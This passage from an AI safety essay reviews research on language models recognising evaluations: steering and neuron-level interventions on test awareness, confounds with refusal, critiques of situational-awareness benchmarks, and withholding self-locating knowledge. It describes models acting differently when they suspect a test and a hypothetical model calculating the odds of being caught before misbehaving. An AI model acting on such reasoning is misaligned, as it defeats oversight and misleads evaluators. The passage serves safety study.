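Researchers can do this by steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations or subtracting it. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, trained a probe on passages from artificial scenarios in which models showed awareness of a test. They then steered three models on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. The table lists how often the models showed awareness of being evaluated.

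| Model | Steered away from awareness (%) | No steering (%) | Steered towards awareness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 0.0 | 22.9 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 64.2 |
| Distill-Qwen | 0.0 | 7.1 | 19.1 |

The direction came from prompts other than HarmBench's, so it was not specific to that benchmark. Steering in such experiments also changed how often models complied with harmful requests. According to Li and colleagues, work in Anthropic's system cards and elsewhere found that steering or removing directions related to test awareness also affected other safety-related behaviour.

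Models may behave better because they think someone is testing them, which is the natural interpretation. But a direction for test awareness may overlap with the one that makes a model refuse requests. Steering would then change refusals directly, whatever the model believed about its situation. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two effects in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*.

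Feng and colleagues worked with individual neurons, each of which contributes one number to a layer's computation. Another language model marked the sentences in which a model's reasoning mentioned a test. The researchers then identified the neurons whose activity differed most between those sentences and the rest of the same reasoning, and held each one at its average value outside those sentences. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers.

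The models mentioned tests in 12.6 to 51.8 per cent of responses, depending on the model and benchmark. Holding 5,000 of the selected neurons fixed reduced the share to at most 1.4 per cent without changing accuracy on tests of general ability, though QwQ-32B refused fewer harmful requests. Holding the random neurons fixed had little effect.

Fewer remarks about being tested were not the main reason QwQ refused less often. Holding 1,000 neurons fixed greatly reduced these remarks on one benchmark but left refusals close to their original level. Feng and colleagues also looked at questions on which QwQ never mentioned a test, with or without the intervention. Holding 30,000 neurons fixed lowered the refusal rate on these questions from 56.5 to 46.4 per cent, while holding random neurons fixed lowered it to 54.5 per cent.

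To measure the direct effect on refusals, they repeated the intervention but preserved whatever the affected layers had contributed along the refusal direction. Using 440 questions with three attempts each, they divided the fall in refusals into three parts:

- 48 to 57 per cent came from the direct effect on the refusal direction;
- 4 to 10 per cent came from responses that had originally mentioned a test, and this share may be zero given the uncertainty;
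- 39 to 47 per cent came from other internal changes, which may include a weaker unspoken awareness of being tested.

The last figure is an upper limit on the effect of unspoken awareness in responses that never mentioned a test. Feng and colleagues also measured unspoken awareness with a probe, before the model began to reason. The score fell by 1.98 with the selected neurons and by 1.07 with random ones, so more than half of the fall may have been unrelated to the neurons they chose. Refusals were the only behavior they measured, and they broke the effect down this way only in QwQ. Suspicion of a test might affect a model's willingness to deceive its developers more or less than it affects refusals.

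A steered test therefore does not directly measure how a model would behave if it believed the setting was real. In the earlier example, suppose steering removes all suspicion and misbehaviour in tests rises from 2.8 to 13 per cent. The true rate for a model that believes the setting is real is 10 per cent, so 3 points of the increase are a side effect of steering and make the model look worse than it is. A steering direction that also strengthened refusals would make the model look better than it is, which is more dangerous. When OpenAI steered o3 in either direction, its behaviour sometimes improved and sometimes worsened, so developers cannot assume they know whether the error will make a model look better or worse.

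Anthropic ran most of the important evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6 both with and without steering against test awareness. It reports that the model's reasoning about whether it was in training or a test had a moderate effect on its behaviour, mainly on its willingness to cooperate with misuse. Anthropic judged the remaining risk manageable partly because it had studied real use inside the company and in a pilot release. Developers may have to develop new steering for every model, because Heidari and colleagues found that the effect of steering in the OLMo models grew with each stage of training and became concentrated in fewer layers.

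### Whether the tests measure the right thing

Some critics doubt that the existing tests measure situational awareness. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, the review that called the evidence conflicted, counts three studies for it and three against. The reviewers' main concern about the positive studies is memorisation. A model may recognise a public benchmark because it saw the questions in training, and may describe its own habits by repeating learned phrases. They doubt that the transcript-sorting study by Needham and colleagues measures situational awareness, particularly for the first reason.

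They also object that scores on the Situational Awareness Dataset correlate moderately with scores on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. A better score might therefore mean only that a model is more capable overall. Many safety benchmarks have this overlap, which could let a company present a general improvement in its models as progress on safety.

Some overlap with general ability is expected, though, because a model needs general knowledge and reasoning to work out its situation. A moderate correlation also leaves much of the variation in scores unexplained. At 0.6, for instance, general ability would account for 0.6², or 36 per cent, of it. A better way to isolate self-location is to ask a model the same questions about itself and about another system, as Blandfort and Pawar did, because general ability should help with both.

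If a model behaves well because it remembers a benchmark, the results are misleading even if it has no broader understanding of its situation. Testers can solve this problem by writing new tests, but that would not help if the model could recognise unfamiliar tests as tests. Anthropic creates many of its test scenarios from scratch for each run, and the public datasets it uses contain marker strings that let it keep them out of training.

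The review's scoring is also questionable. It counts three studies as evidence against situational awareness, including the one that introduced the Situational Awareness Dataset, partly because of the correlation with MMLU. But a flaw in a test that models do well on only weakens the evidence that they have the ability. It doesn't show that they lack it. Another of the three is Binder's *Looking Inward*, which presents its results as evidence of privileged access. Without these two, the count would be one strong study against situational awareness and three weaker ones for it. The studies also concern different abilities. Binder studied introspection, Needham studied whether models recognize tests, and DeepMind studied whether agents could find and use facts about their surroundings.

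The reviewers searched for studies only up to August 2025 and warn that their verdicts do not apply to more capable systems. They advise regulators to favour tests of deceptive behaviour over self-reports and introspection. This advice fits the fact that a model can deceive its testers without accurate introspection. But a model's suspicion that it is being tested distorts behavioural tests most directly, so regulators who follow the advice will also have to measure whether the model recognises the tests.

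### Withholding self-location

Some safety researchers propose leaving a model uncertain about its own situation. It would keep the knowledge of the world that makes it useful, but would be very unsure, or even wrong, about which system it is, where and when it is running, and whether its actions have real effects.

A model that cannot tell tests from real use will suspect a test equally often in both, so the formula gives a gap of zero. This is appealing because if the model misbehaves, it will also do so in tests, where developers can see it unless it happens too rarely for them to notice.

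A model that is unsure whether it is being tested may decide not to misbehave at all. Suppose getting caught would be nine times as bad for the model as succeeding would be good. It should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that it is in a test. But if it knows that companies run a million real conversations for every thousand tests, it may put the chance at 0.1 per cent and take the risk. A model that thinks of itself as choosing for every copy in the same position might still hold back, because it would expect some copies to get caught before release, which would prevent the others from ever acting. The effect of uncertainty therefore depends on how a model reasons about choices it shares with its copies.

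Developers could try to create this uncertainty by removing text about language models, the company that makes them and how it tests them from the training data. Feng and colleagues cite evidence that knowing how evaluations work can raise a model's measured safety, so removing such text might make test results more representative. But a filter can miss scattered hints, and the City 50337 experiment showed that a model can combine many separate clues into a fact that no document states. An agent with web search can also find the removed text online.

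In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose that companies build a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions instead of pursuing goals in the world. Such a system needs less information about where it is, because it does not choose actions from a particular position. However, someone could connect it to software that repeatedly prompts it for the next action and carries out its answers. The combined system would act from a particular computer, and the software could describe that computer in its prompts.

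Critics of withholding situational information from models object that rough clues may be enough for a model to do harm. Someone who wants help with an advertising campaign has to describe the product and its intended buyers. From this, the model learns almost nothing about the computer it runs on, but it does learn who is meant to read its words, and it could use that to influence people.

Users can also restore self-locating knowledge that developers have removed. A user can tell the model its name, the date and that its actions are real in one sentence of a prompt. If a company publishes the weights, anyone can train the knowledge back in. A malicious user may not need to restore it, because a capable model without this knowledge could still carry out a harmful plan that someone gave it, and the result could look the same to the victims as if the model had formed the plan itself.

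The most practical objection to withholding this knowledge is that useful agents, such as Carlsmith's scheduling assistant, need much of it. But developers do not have to withhold all of it. Such an assistant can know the date without knowing how its developer's tests differ from real requests.

Anthropic already attempts this more limited kind of withholding when it makes tests realistic. It gives the model the same instructions and tools as in ordinary use of Claude Code, its coding product. It also bases some scenarios on real work inside the company and uses a filter to replace messages that look artificial. These measures make the model less likely to suspect that it is being tested, without hiding anything it needs for its work.

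Uncertainty also creates a danger. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly in a test because it thinks that actions in a simulation have no consequences. If it mistakes a real setting for a simulation, it can do damage, as the Claude models did when they thought outside companies' systems were part of an exercise.

Suppose the rates from the earlier example are reversed, so that the model misbehaves 10 per cent of the time when it suspects a test and 1 per cent of the time when it believes the setting is real. It then misbehaves in 8.2 per cent of tests and 2.8 per cent of real uses, and 2 points of the latter come from real uses that it mistook for tests. If developers made the two settings indistinguishable and the model suspected a test half the time in each, both rates would be 5.5 per cent. The tests would be accurate, but the model would misbehave almost twice as often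 in real use as before.
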